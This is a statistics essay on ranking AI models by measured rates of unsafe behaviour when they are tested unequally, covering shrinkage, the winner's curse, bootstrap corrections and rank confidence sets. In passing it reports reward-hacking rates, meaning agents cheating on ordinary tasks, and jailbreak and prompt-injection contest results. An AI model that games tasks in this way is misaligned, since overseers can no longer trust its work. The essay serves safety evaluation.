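# Whether to discount uncertain scores when listing the most dangerous AI models

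## Ranking candidates that have not been tested equally

AI evaluators test language models for dangerous behaviour, such as helping a user make a weapon or obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. Many then make a short list of the worst cases. A developer may use such a list to choose which checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) to investigate, and a red team (a group that attacks models to find their weaknesses) may use one to choose which attack prompts to develop further.

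The scores in these rankings contain random error, which is often much larger for some models than for others. A model that misbehaved in 5 of 11 tests has a worse score than one that misbehaved in 158 of 525, but its score is less certain because it is based on so few tests. Whether the first model should rank above the second depends on how the ranking treats uncertainty, and more than one approach is defensible.

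A *candidate* is anything that an evaluator ranks, whether a model, a checkpoint or a red-team prompt. Its *danger score* is its measured rate of unsafe behaviour. The *top list* is the fixed number or share of candidates that the evaluator reports as most dangerous.

### Danger scores and their random error

Gray Swan, a security start-up in Pittsburgh, publishes many danger scores. It also helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stress-test models before release, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures reward hacking, among other things, as the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. In November 2026 the figure was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

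Some published safety numbers are not danger scores in this sense. One example is the index that the testing company Artificial Analysis launched with *Toward a safer future* (2026). It combines a model's refusals of harmful requests with its answers to harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

The *true rate* is the danger score that a candidate would get with unlimited testing under the same protocol. A measured score differs from it for two reasons. The test may happen to include questions that are unusually easy or hard for the model, and the model may answer the same question differently on a second try. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates these effects by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The second effect appeared in the contest described in *How Vulnerable Are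 AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where the organisers reran attacks that had already beaten a model on the same model, and some of them failed.

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let a candidate's true rate be p, and score each attempt 1 if the candidate behaves unsafely and 0 if it does not. A single attempt then has mean p and variance p(1 − p). If the n attempts are independent their variances add, so the number of unsafe results has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n gives the danger score and divides the variance by n², which leaves

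variance of the score = p(1 − p)/n.

The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical size of the random error. Evaluators don't know p, so they use the observed score instead. A score of 30% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points after 10 attempts, 4.6 after 100 and 1.4 after 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts. The error also depends on p, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

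With few attempts, the formula understates the uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small tests whose true scores were known and built the usual 95% interval around each measured score, 1.96 standard errors either way. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The formula does worst when a candidate does nothing unsafe in, say, ten attempts, because the standard error is then zero, which implies that the true rate is known exactly. One alternative the paper recommends starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the results. For this candidate, it gives an expected rate of 8% and a 95% interval that reaches 28%.

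Wrongly assuming that results are independent can cause more error than a small sample. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the links between questions roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34, so the questions carried about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would. Attempts in a red-teaming contest are also linked. Dziemian and colleagues report that the 50 most active of their 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and a participant who finds an attack that works will naturally try it again.

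None of these corrections fixes a flaw in the protocol itself. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually can't see either, so the resulting rates would not describe ordinary use even with more attempts.

### Where unequal precision comes from

An *evaluation budget* is the number of prompts, attempts or hours an evaluator spends on one candidate. When budgets differ, standard errors usually differ too. Statisticians call this heteroskedasticity, or more plainly, *unequal precision*.

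An evaluator with few candidates can largely avoid unequal testing. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models "under identical conditions" for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks them by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one, or reliably get past its safeguards. Equal coverage is harder to maintain across dozens of models released at different times. Gray Swan's tracker had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks in early December 2026, but not every model had a result on every benchmark. The benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse covered 54 models each, and the one for reward hacking covered 20. Among the reports from mid-November, the one on GPT-6.2 Astra had 16 results and the one on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.

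Averaging each model's results into a single hazard score would give Neon a standard error about 1.4 times Astra's, if the results were independent and equally noisy. Neon's average would also cover a different mix of hazards, which is a separate problem. However, uneven coverage across benchmarks does not mean that models were tested unequally within any one benchmark. Gray Swan may well have put the same prompts to all 54 models.

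The same caution applies to the company's public contests. From 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 red teamers sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models on its Arena platform, and Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt. The attackers got past a model's safeguards 157,308 times (2.8% of attempts). Across the 24 models in the ranking, the break rate ran from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The tracker's front page has these totals but no standard errors or count of attempts per model, so it is unclear whether some models faced more attempts than others.

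Unequal testing would hardly affect the broad order. An equal split would have given each model about 219,000 attempts, and the 11.4% score a standard error of about 0.07 points. With a tenth as many attempts, the standard error would be about 0.2 points. Even if related messages tripled these errors, as related questions did on DROP, random error could not explain a gap between 0.3% and 11.4%.

Some of the attempt counts are public for the contest that Dziemian and colleagues organised on the same platform, and they were unequal. Participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and could switch freely between them, though the platform hid the models' names. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts, of which 8.5% succeeded, and Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000, of which 0.5% succeeded. GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main waves. Three models could not process images, so they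 were tested on only 29 of the 37 scenarios. By the simple formula, the standard error was 0.20 points for Gemini and 0.06 for Claude. Gemini's score was less precise in absolute terms, despite the larger number of attempts, because its rate was much further from zero.

A different starting date can also change the score itself. OpenAI's o3 entered late in an earlier Arena contest, which had 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) warns that this may have inflated o3's attack success rate.

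Unequal precision matters most where testing is expensive and budgets are small. Bowyer and colleagues note that specialised benchmarks, with expert labels or long tasks, often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task. A large number of runs does not always help. Gray Swan's reward-hacking score, for example, is a mean over 25 scenarios. If those scenarios are treated as a sample of all the ones the company might have written, the 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen could have a standard error of up to about 8 points, however many times the agent repeated each scenario. The error would be that large if the agent always cheated in some scenarios and never in the others.

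### Combining a score with what is known about the population

How often other models misbehave is evidence about a candidate, in addition to its own score. If most models misbehave in 10 to 30% of attempts, a score of 60% from a handful of attempts is more likely to be partly luck than the same score from thousands. Bayesian statistics makes this exact by combining the candidate's score with a *prior*, the distribution of true rates across the population of candidates. The result is the *posterior*, the distribution of that candidate's true rate.

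The standard version uses two normal distributions (bell curves). Write t for a candidate's true rate, X for its score and s for its standard error:

- given t, the score X is Normal(t, s²);
- across the population, t is Normal(m, v).

Here m is the population mean and v is the variance of the true rates, so the square root of v is their standard deviation, or spread. In a normal model each source of information counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The score has precision 1/s² and the prior 1/v. The precisions add up to the precision of the posterior, and the posterior mean is the average of X and m with the precisions as weights. Rearranging gives

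posterior mean = m + (X − m) · v/(v + s²)

posterior variance = vs²/(v + s²).

The fraction v/(v + s²) lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of the score's distance from the population mean, m, that the estimate keeps. When s is tiny, the fraction is close to 1 and the estimate is almost equal to the score. When s is large, the estimate moves most of the way to m. This pull toward the population mean, which is stronger for noisier scores, is called *shrinkage*.

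Suppose a candidate scores 50% and the population has a mean of 20% and a spread of 10 points. If the standard error is 10 points, the fraction is 100/(100 + 100), or one half, so the posterior mean is 35% and the posterior standard deviation is 7.1 points. If the standard error is 5 points, the fraction rises to 0.8, the posterior mean rises to 44%, and the posterior standard deviation falls to 4.5 points. An evaluator may care less about the mean than about the *tail probability*, the posterior probability that the true rate exceeds a given bar. For a bar of 40%, the tail probability is about 24% with the larger standard error and 81% with the smaller one.

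The evaluator can estimate m and v from the scores of all the candidates and then use them as the prior for each one, a method called *empirical Bayes*. The scores vary because of both real differences and random error, so their variance is on average v plus the mean of s². A simple estimate of v is therefore the variance of the scores minus the mean of s². If the scores have a variance of 200 and the squared standard errors average 100, the estimate of v is 100. With only a handful of candidates, this estimate is very rough.

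The model makes two simplifications. Its normal prior, with mean 20 and spread 10, puts about 2% of candidates below a rate of zero, which is impossible, but the error is small enough to ignore for most purposes. The more serious simplification is that every candidate gets the same prior whatever its standard error. This assumption, *prior independence*, means that the amount of testing carries no information about how dangerous a candidate is. It fails if, for instance, evaluators spend more time on the AI models that already worry them.

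### Four models

Suppose an evaluator has tested a large population of models in which the true rates have a mean of 20% and a spread of 10 points. Four of them have drawn attention:

| Model | Danger score | Standard error | Attempts (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46% | 15 points | 11 |
| B | 38% | 10 points | 24 |
| C | 32% | 4 points | 136 |
| D | 30% | 2 points | 525 |

Solving the earlier formula for the number of attempts gives n = p(1 − p)/s². For A, that is 0.46 × 0.54/0.15², or about 11. With so few attempts, the standard errors of A and B are themselves uncertain. If A's true rate were 20%, its standard error over 11 attempts would be 12 points instead of 15. The example nevertheless treats the standard errors as known.

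It is unclear which model is the most dangerous. A has the highest score by a wide margin, but its 95% interval runs from 17% to 75%, and the intervals of all four models include every rate from 27% to 33%. A's score is also doubtful because high rates are rare in the population. About one model in six has a true rate above 30%, and only about one in 200 has a true rate above 46%. On the other hand, 525 attempts have almost ruled out a true rate much above 34% for D, while A could still have one because it has been tested only eleven times.

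Evaluators can rank unequally tested models in four main ways. They can rank by raw score and print the standard error alongside, though scores picked for being extreme tend to overstate the true rate (the *winner's curse*). They can discount uncertain scores heavily by ranking on the posterior mean. They can discount them less with a rule such as the *r-value*. A model's r-value is the smallest top share, such as the top 5%, whose list includes it when models are ranked by their probability of truly belonging in that share. Or they can put uncertain models first, because a model with little testing may be far more dangerous than its results so far suggest.

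## Ranking by the raw score and reporting its uncertainty

The simplest list ranks models by danger score and prints each score's standard error beside it. For the four models in the example, the order is A, B, C, D. The least tested model, A, comes first, which often happens in raw rankings because noisy scores are more likely to be extreme. Raw rankings still have advantages over rankings that adjust for uncertainty.

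### The case for the raw order

A raw ranking needs no prior. An evaluator who discounts uncertain scores must first decide which population a model belongs to and how true rates are distributed in it, and a wrong choice can badly distort the results. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) tested empirical Bayes on simulated data for neighbourhoods in 50 American commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work), using a normal prior for how well children from poor families in each neighbourhood later do. The resulting intervals contained the true value only 1% of the time in the worst zone and a little over 80% in the best. On average, they missed it more often in zones where a normal curve fitted the data badly.

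Anyone with each model's test results can check a raw ranking on a calculator, and a developer who thinks its model is ranked too high can repeat the test. If the evaluator has shrunk the scores, the developer can also contest the prior, and the argument shifts from the model's behaviour to the evaluator's statistical methods.

A raw ranking also orders any two models by their own results alone. Under empirical Bayes, every other model's score affects their order, because all the scores together determine the prior. Suppose the evaluator adds a batch of new models and the estimated spread of true rates rises from 10 to 20 points, while the mean stays at 20%. A ranking by posterior mean would then move A above D, although nobody had tested either model again.

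A statistical argument also supports the raw order. If an evaluator knows nothing about the population and treats every true rate as equally likely, the true difference between two models has a normal distribution centred on the difference between their scores. Its standard deviation is √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard errors. The model with the higher score is therefore more likely to be the more dangerous one, however noisy its score is. For A and D, the difference is 16 points with a standard deviation of 15.1, so the probability that A is more dangerous is about 85%.

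The premise is weak because the evaluator in the example knows that true rates in the population average 20% and rarely exceed 40%. Taking this into account lowers the probability that A is more dangerous than D from 85% to about 43%.

In the normal model, these approaches can produce different orders only when the evaluator has measured some candidates more precisely than others. If the standard error s is the same for all candidates, shrinkage pulls every score the same fraction of the way toward the population mean, so the posterior mean rises linearly with the score. The posterior variance is also the same for every candidate, so the probability of exceeding any given bar rises with the score too. A rule that favours uncertain candidates by adding some multiple of s to each score adds the same amount to all of them, which leaves the order unchanged.

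Models tested with the same number of attempts can still have different standard errors, because the error also depends on the true rate. Even so, ranking them by posterior mean under a beta prior, a common choice for rates, gives the same order as ranking by raw score. If the prior has parameters a and b, the posterior mean after x unsafe results in n attempts is (x + a)/(n + a + b), which rises with x when n is the same for every model.

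### Why the top score is usually too high

Testing every model equally settles their order, but the top score still usually overstates the model's true rate, because a model is most likely to come first when its random error is large and positive. Petroleum engineers first described this *winner's curse* in auctions for oil leases, where the winning company was often the one that had most overestimated the amount of oil.

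The size of the effect is easiest to derive when the models do not differ at all. Let k models have the same true rate t and the same standard error s, with independent errors. Each score is then t + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The highest score belongs to the model with the highest Z, which gives

top score = t + s · max(Z₁, …, Zₖ)

expected overstatement = s · E[max(Z₁, …, Zₖ)].

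With two models, the maximum is the average of the two Zs plus half the gap between them. The average has mean zero and the gap has mean 2/√π, so the expected maximum is 1/√π, or about 0.56. For larger k, the expected maximum is the integral of z · kφ(z)Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ over all z, which a computer can evaluate. Here φ is the density of the standard normal and Φ is its cumulative distribution.

| Equally dangerous models | Expected maximum of the Zs | Overstatement if s is 4 points | Chance that the top model's 95% interval contains its true rate |
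|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 points | 95% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 points | 78% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 9.0 points | 28% |

The last column comes from a similar calculation. The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it misses the true score when the highest Z is above 1.96. One Z stays below that limit with probability 0.975, and all ten do with probability 0.975¹⁰, or 78%. With two models, the interval still contains the true score 95% of the time, because the top score is hardly ever far too low. The usual interval is guaranteed 95% coverage only for a model that the evaluator chose in advance, as the review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains.

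Real models differ, and the curse weakens as the gaps between them grow. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models and 500 tasks. When the true rates were 50.0% and 50.5%, the higher score overstated its model's true rate by 1.25 points on average, and the model with the lower true rate came first in 43% of simulated trials. When the true rates were 50% and 60%, the overstatement was less than 0.01 points. The curse is also small when scores are very precise. In Gray Swan's November contest, a standard error of 0.07 points would inflate the top score among 24 equally vulnerable models by only about 0.14 points.

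The model with the lowest danger score, by contrast, probably looks safer than it is, so a developer who advertises the best safety score in a ranking is usually overstating its model's safety. In simulations of a league table of 50 commuting zones, *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) found that estimates near the top were too high, those near the bottom were too low, and the usual 95% intervals missed the true value too often at both ends. The bias almost vanished in simulations with estimates from much larger samples.

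Unequal precision makes a raw list worse because the models with the noisiest scores cluster at both ends. If 100 models all have a true rate of 20% and an evaluator tests each one 11 times, about five will misbehave at least five times, as A did, and about nine will not misbehave at all. With 525 attempts each, nearly all 100 would score between 15% and 25%. If both groups were ranked together, the lightly tested models would fill the top and bottom of the list.

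Real differences between models reduce this effect but don't remove it. If true rates have variance v, scores with standard error s have a standard deviation of √(v + s²). In the example, that is 18.0 points for models tested as little as A and 10.2 points for models tested as much as D. If half of the models had A's standard error and half had D's, about 92% of the models scoring above 45% would come from the lightly tested half, even though each half would contain the same number of models with true rates above 45%.

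So a raw list can include the wrong models as well as overstate how dangerous they are. *Bayesian ranking and selection with applications to field studies* (Bowen, 2022) describes the extreme case with a forecasting team that recruited the top 2% of participants in a tournament. If the participants had been about equally skilled, nearly all the variation in their results would have been luck, and 98% of the recruits would not have belonged to the true top 2%.

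### Correcting a leaderboard for luck

Xu and colleagues propose keeping the raw order and publishing a correction alongside it. They studied leaderboards for skills such as coding and customer service, where a high score is good, but the same statistics apply to a ranking of dangerous models.

Their method is a variant of the bootstrap, a technique that estimates random error by repeatedly drawing new samples from data already collected. It starts from a table with a row for each of the N tasks and a column for each model:

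1. Draw m tasks at random with replacement, where m is N to the power 0.9, rounded down. For 500 tasks, m is 268. Each draw takes a task's whole row, so every model faces the same tasks.
2. Score the models on the drawn tasks and rank them.
3. For each position in this new ranking, take the model that landed there and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks. For first place, the difference measures how lucky the winner of this draw was.
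4. Repeat the procedure 5,000 times and average the differences for each position.
5. Multiply each average by √(m/N), because scores based on fewer tasks contain more error. Subtract the result from the published score at that position.

The ordinary bootstrap draws N tasks each time. It corrects too little when models are nearly tied, because it treats the whole gap between their published scores as real when part of it is luck. Drawing fewer tasks adds enough noise to outweigh such gaps, but it overcorrects somewhat when one model is well ahead. For the pair with true rates of 50% and 60%, this method subtracted 0.18 points on average from a score that needed almost no correction.

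The same draws show how uncertain each model's rank is. Xu and colleagues record how often each model falls in each position and report the range of positions that covers the middle 80% of draws. They then group the models into tiers. Each tier starts with the highest-ranked model not yet placed and adds the next model down as long as all the ranges in the tier share at least one position.

Xu and colleagues applied this report format to 14 benchmarks. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench (988 prompts) to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench (50 tasks). It exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, the leading tier contained more than one model.

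The main case is a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, with 173 models and 500 tasks. Two models shared the lead at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. They took first place in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third model did so in 26.4%. The top tier contained thirteen models. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9 points attributed to luck. Since the expected overstatement falls with the square root of the number of tasks, reducing it to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks.

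The correction is more stable than the tiers. Widening the ranges from 80% to 99% of draws expanded the top tier from 13 models to 29. Xu and colleagues separately let tasks from the same software project vary together, as tasks might if some models happened to suit that project. The correction for first place hardly changed, but the top tier shrank to four models.

To test the correction on real data, they randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, ranking the models on one half and rescoring them on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the top model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the error was still 3.2 points after correction, down from 7.8. On two benchmarks with a clear leader, the method overcorrected, leaving the corrected score further than the raw score from the score on the other half.

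The authors also built 100 artificial benchmarks that resembled SWE-bench Verified but had known true scores, and used them to compare their method with three others. The results for the top-ranked model were:

| Correction | Average overstatement left (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
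| Sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Beta-binomial empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |

The root mean squared error includes both random scatter and systematic bias. Sample splitting, which estimates the luck from random half-splits of the tasks, removed nearly all the bias, but its correction varied more from one benchmark to the next.

The empirical Bayes method fitted a beta prior to all 173 scores and replaced each score with its posterior mean. It removed only about 22% of the bias, while the m-out-of-N bootstrap removed 85%. This is probably because the 173 models differed so widely in ability that the fitted prior was broad and shrank each score by only about 0.3 points. Luck in the top scores came mostly from competition among a few closely matched leaders, which a smooth prior fitted to all the models does not capture. The fit also ignored that models tend to fail on the same tasks.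 These results are evidence against this particular prior more than against empirical Bayes in general. They also have no bearing on the order of the list, because every model took the same number of tasks, so the posterior means ranked the models exactly as the raw scores did.

The same assumption limits what the method can do for A, B, C and D. Xu and colleagues resample whole rows, which requires that all models take the same tasks. They also apply one correction to each position in the ranking, whichever model holds it. That is reasonable when all the scores are about equally precise, but when some models have been tested less than others, first place would need a larger correction if A held it than if D did. They correct each score and report how uncertain each rank is, but they keep the raw order even where the corrected scores would imply a different one, so a model never moves down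 for having had little testing.

### Which ranks the data can rule out

The bootstrap rank ranges show how the order varies from draw to draw, but they are not guaranteed to contain all the true ranks. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2021) develops ranges that have this guarantee and allow each candidate its own standard error.

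To find the possible ranks of one candidate, an evaluator computes an interval for the difference between its score and each other candidate's score. The intervals must be wide enough that they all contain the true differences at once with 95% probability. If d of the p candidates are clearly more dangerous than this one and u are clearly less dangerous, its true rank lies between d + 1 and p − u.

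Mogstad and colleagues illustrate the method with five commuting zones, ranked by how well children from poor families do as adults. Linton was so far ahead that its true rank could only be first. Jordan came fourth, but its standard error was five times as large as those of the two zones just above it, and its true rank could have been anything from second to fifth.

This procedure gives a *marginal* confidence set for a single candidate. An evaluator who wants ranges that hold for all candidates together needs *simultaneous* sets, which are at least as wide. The most useful version for a danger list is a set that has a 95% probability of including all of the truly worst candidates, such as the worst five. An evaluator who investigates every candidate in that set will rarely miss one that belonged on the list.

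That guarantee can make the list long. In *csranks*, a paper presenting software for these methods, Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) analysed the mathematics scores of 37 countries in the 2018 PISA tests of 15-year-olds. The set for the top five contained 12 countries. The United Kingdom came 13th, but its true rank could have been anywhere from 7th to 23rd.

The problem grows with the number of candidates. Mogstad and colleagues found fairly narrow ranges for the 50 most populous commuting zones in the United States, but when they ranked all the zones in the country, they often could not tell whether a given zone ranked high or low.

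Among A, B, C and D, the largest gap relative to its error is the 16 points between A and D, and even an ordinary 95% interval around that gap runs from −14 to 46 points. The intervals for the other five pairs also include zero. Any of the four models could therefore hold any rank, and the method's confidence set for the most dangerous model includes all of them. The guarantee is only approximate here, because it relies on large samples and A has had 11 attempts.

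Candidates with little testing are hard to exclude from such a set until they are tested further. That suits an evaluator whose main fear is missing a dangerous model, but it also means that the set grows whenever someone adds a barely tested candidate, even an ordinary one.

Narrower ranges are available, but they are less reliable. PISA's organisers have published ranges from an ordinary bootstrap, which Mogstad and colleagues show can fail when scores are close together. In simulations based on nine datasets, Bowen found that ranges built from a Bayesian posterior distribution were substantially narrower than those of Mogstad and colleagues. However, the Bayesian ranges meant to contain every candidate's true rank 95% of the time did so 91% of the time on average, and only 76% of the time on the worst dataset.

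### How dangerous the top candidate is

A rank set lists a candidate's possible positions but not its likely true rate. Someone deciding whether to delay a model's release may care more about the rate. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey take the rule that picked the winner as given and estimate the winner's true value, correcting for how it was picked.

Their leading example is JOBSTART, a trial of training programmes for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. Twelve sites showed little effect. At the thirteenth, in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The government then tried to replicate the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. In simulations based on the original trial, the usual estimate for the best site was too high about 85% of the time, and the usual 95% interval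 contained the true effect only about 80% of the time.

When Andrews and colleagues applied their correction to the actual data, however, the San Jose estimate hardly changed. They concluded that the winner's curse alone could not explain the failure to reproduce it, and that other differences between the programmes or the places must have contributed. Similarly, if an AI model tops a danger list and then behaves better in a second test, the reason may be luck in the first test, but it may also be a change in the prompts or the test conditions.

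A could come first only by scoring above B's 38%. Under the normal model, A's winning score therefore comes from a bell curve with everything below 38% cut off. The corrected estimate is the true rate that would make A's actual score of 46% the median of that truncated curve. For a standard error of 15 points, it is about 31%. This estimate is *median-unbiased*, meaning it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

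So A's estimate falls by 15 points without any prior, and ends up close to D's raw score of 30%. But the 95% interval from the same truncated distribution runs from below zero, which is impossible for a rate, to about 73%, so it sets no useful lower limit on how dangerous A is. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that such intervals can be infinitely long when the best candidates are very close together.

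This *conditional* interval is so wide because it has to contain the true rate 95% of the time among just those cases in which this particular candidate wins. Andrews and colleagues recommend a *hybrid* interval for most purposes, which has to contain the winner's true rate 95% of the time on average over all the candidates that might have won. They first construct a very wide interval that would be valid for any winner, then apply the conditional correction within its limits.

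They compared the methods on the neighbourhood data, where the quantity of interest was how much higher children's adult incomes ranked in the best areas than in a typical one:

| Method | Average estimate (percentile points) | Average interval width (percentile points) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual, uncorrected | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

Other statisticians have tried to make the intervals narrower. Hybrid intervals are somewhat wider than the usual ones even when one candidate stands far above the rest, and the method in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) aims to avoid this. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add a little randomness to the choice of the top candidates. They report shorter intervals than existing methods produce, and selections almost as good as an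 ordinary top list. They name leaderboards of AI models as one possible use.

Corrected estimates are a poor basis for a new ranking. *Inference for Losers* extends the conditional method to every place in a league table by cutting off the bell curve at the scores just above and just below each candidate. In one noisy table, Cleveland came third with an estimate of 0.124 and Fort Worth fourth with 0.121. The conditional correction changed Cleveland's estimate to −2.5 and Fort Worth's to 1.2, mainly because each estimate was so close to those next to it in the table. *Inference for Losers* explicitly aims to draw conclusions from a given ranking, not to improve it.

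A simpler remedy is to choose the top list with one set of tests and estimate the listed models' true rates with another. Because the second set wasn't used for the selection, the winner's curse does not affect those estimates. Splitting a fixed amount of data makes the selection worse, however. In the JOBSTART simulations, using only half of the data to pick the best site reduced the true effect at the chosen site by over 25% on average. An AI evaluator can often avoid that loss by drawing up the list from all the existing results and then running new tests on the few models in it.

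### When the intervals do not settle the list

The rank ranges and intervals may not help someone who can investigate only one model. All four rank ranges run from first to fourth, and A's corrected interval rules out very little. Readers may also ignore the intervals and start with the model at the top of the raw list. Which model gets attention would then still depend on chance, even though the evaluator reported the uncertainty.

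One reply is that the test results don't show which of the four models is most dangerous, so placing them all in one tier is more accurate than ranking them. The evaluator can then choose among them using factors the scores omit, such as how many people use each model or how much harm its failures could cause. The evaluator could also run more tests. Another 100 attempts on A, a fifth as many as D has already had, would cut A's standard error from 15 points to about 5.

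Tiers are also partly arbitrary, since the number of models in the top one depends on how wide the evaluator makes the rank ranges. Grades built from posteriors make the trade-off behind each boundary explicit, but they require a prior again. And a tier is not enough when it has more models than the evaluator can investigate. A developer with time to investigate only one of the four must still choose, and the model with the highest raw score is the one that has been tested least.

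## Discounting by the posterior mean

An evaluator who can investigate only one of the four models, and does not want luck to choose it, can rank them by posterior mean. With the example's population mean of 20% and spread of 10 points, the order is:

| Model | Danger score | Share of the distance from 20% that the estimate keeps | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32% | 0.86 | 30.3% |
| D | 30% | 0.96 | 29.6% |
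| B | 38% | 0.50 | 29.0% |
| A | 46% | 0.31 | 28.0% |

A ranks first by raw score but last after discounting. Its score is 26 points above the average model, but its estimate is only 8 points above. D's score is 10 points above the average, and its estimate is 9.6 points above. The estimates are also much closer together than the scores, with 2.3 points between first and last.

Economists often shrink estimates in this way. In *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, Walters (2024) recommends empirical Bayes for the growing number of studies that measure the separate effects of many teachers, hospitals, police officers or judges.

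### What the ranking maximises

Suppose a list has room for k candidates and the evaluator wants their true rates to add up to as much as possible. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

expected total true rate of a list = sum of the posterior means of the candidates on it.

If a list omits a candidate whose posterior mean is higher than that of one it includes, swapping the two raises the total. Therefore, no list can have a higher total than the k candidates with the highest posterior means. The proof requires only that each posterior mean take account of all the data, so it holds even if the distributions are not normal or the candidates are not independent.

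For a list of two, the posterior means select C and D, whose expected total is 60.0 points. The raw scores select A and B, with a total of 57.0.

Maximising the total makes sense if harm is proportional to the rate of unsafe behaviour. For example, a developer who can repair only two of several equally popular models prevents the most unsafe responses by choosing the two with the highest posterior means. But one model at 60% and another at 0% have the same total as two at 30%. An evaluator who mainly fears a single extreme model therefore has a different goal, and the proof does not apply to that goal.

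### Selection needs no second correction

The earlier remedies for the winner's curse subtract something from a score because it ranked first. A posterior mean needs no such correction if the prior is right. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) recounts Philip Dawid's 1994 point that a posterior distribution already accounts for all the data, including the data that led someone to pick the candidate. The posterior is therefore the same whether the evaluator chose the candidate in advance or after seeing the scores.

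Senn checked this with a simulation of drug tests. Each run had ten drugs, with true effects from a normal distribution of variance 1 and random errors of variance 4. With these variances, the shrinkage formula multiplies each observed effect by 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. In 500 runs Senn picked one of the ten drugs at random, and in another 500 he picked the drug with the largest observed effect. The slope of the line relating true to observed effects was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the top drugs. A given score should therefore get the same discount however the drug was chosen. The top drugs lose more points only because their scores are further from the mean.

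Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) uses a formula that expresses the discount in terms of the scores alone. Take all the candidates with standard error s. Let g be the density of their true rates and f the density of their scores, so that f(x) is the integral of g(t) times a normal density with mean t and standard deviation s, evaluated at x. Differentiating that normal density with respect to x multiplies it by (t − x)/s². Averaging over t then gives

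f′(x) = f(x) · (posterior mean − x)/s²

posterior mean = x + s² · f′(x)/f(x).

Among high scores, f falls as x rises, so the last term is negative and the estimate is lower than the score. If f is a normal density with mean m and variance v + s², the formula reduces to the shrinkage rule in the table.

The formula is useful because f describes the scores, which the evaluator can see. Geneticists apply it to the effects of many DNA variants, and *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains that they can do so without knowing the prior. They first divide each estimate by its standard error, which gives all the estimates the same precision. Danger scores from unequal testing have a different f for each standard error. An evaluator who wants to keep the scores as rates would therefore need many candidates at each level of testing or a statistical model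 that links the levels.

The claim that selection needs no further correction depends heavily on the prior. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) cites Dawid's warning that results can become far more sensitive to the prior when someone chooses what to estimate after looking at the data. Senn traces the problem to the assumption that all true effects come independently from one known distribution. Under that assumption, in a test of ten drugs, the results for the other nine add no information about the winner, because the prior already contains everything they could reveal about drugs in general.

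However, drugs with similar chemistry may have similar effects, and then the other drugs' scores help to estimate each drug's effect. In one of Senn's examples, a drug with an observed effect of 3 has an estimated true effect of 2 if it is the only drug tested. If 99 related drugs are also tested, with an average observed effect of 1, and all drugs of that type are equally active, the estimate falls to about 1.

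AI models can belong to families too. Suppose half the variance in true rates lies between families and half within them, and A's family has many other well-tested members. If they average 20%, A's posterior mean is 20 + 26 × 50/(50 + 225), or 24.7%. If they average 35%, A's posterior mean is 37.0%, which would put A first. A single prior for all models gives 28.0% in both cases.

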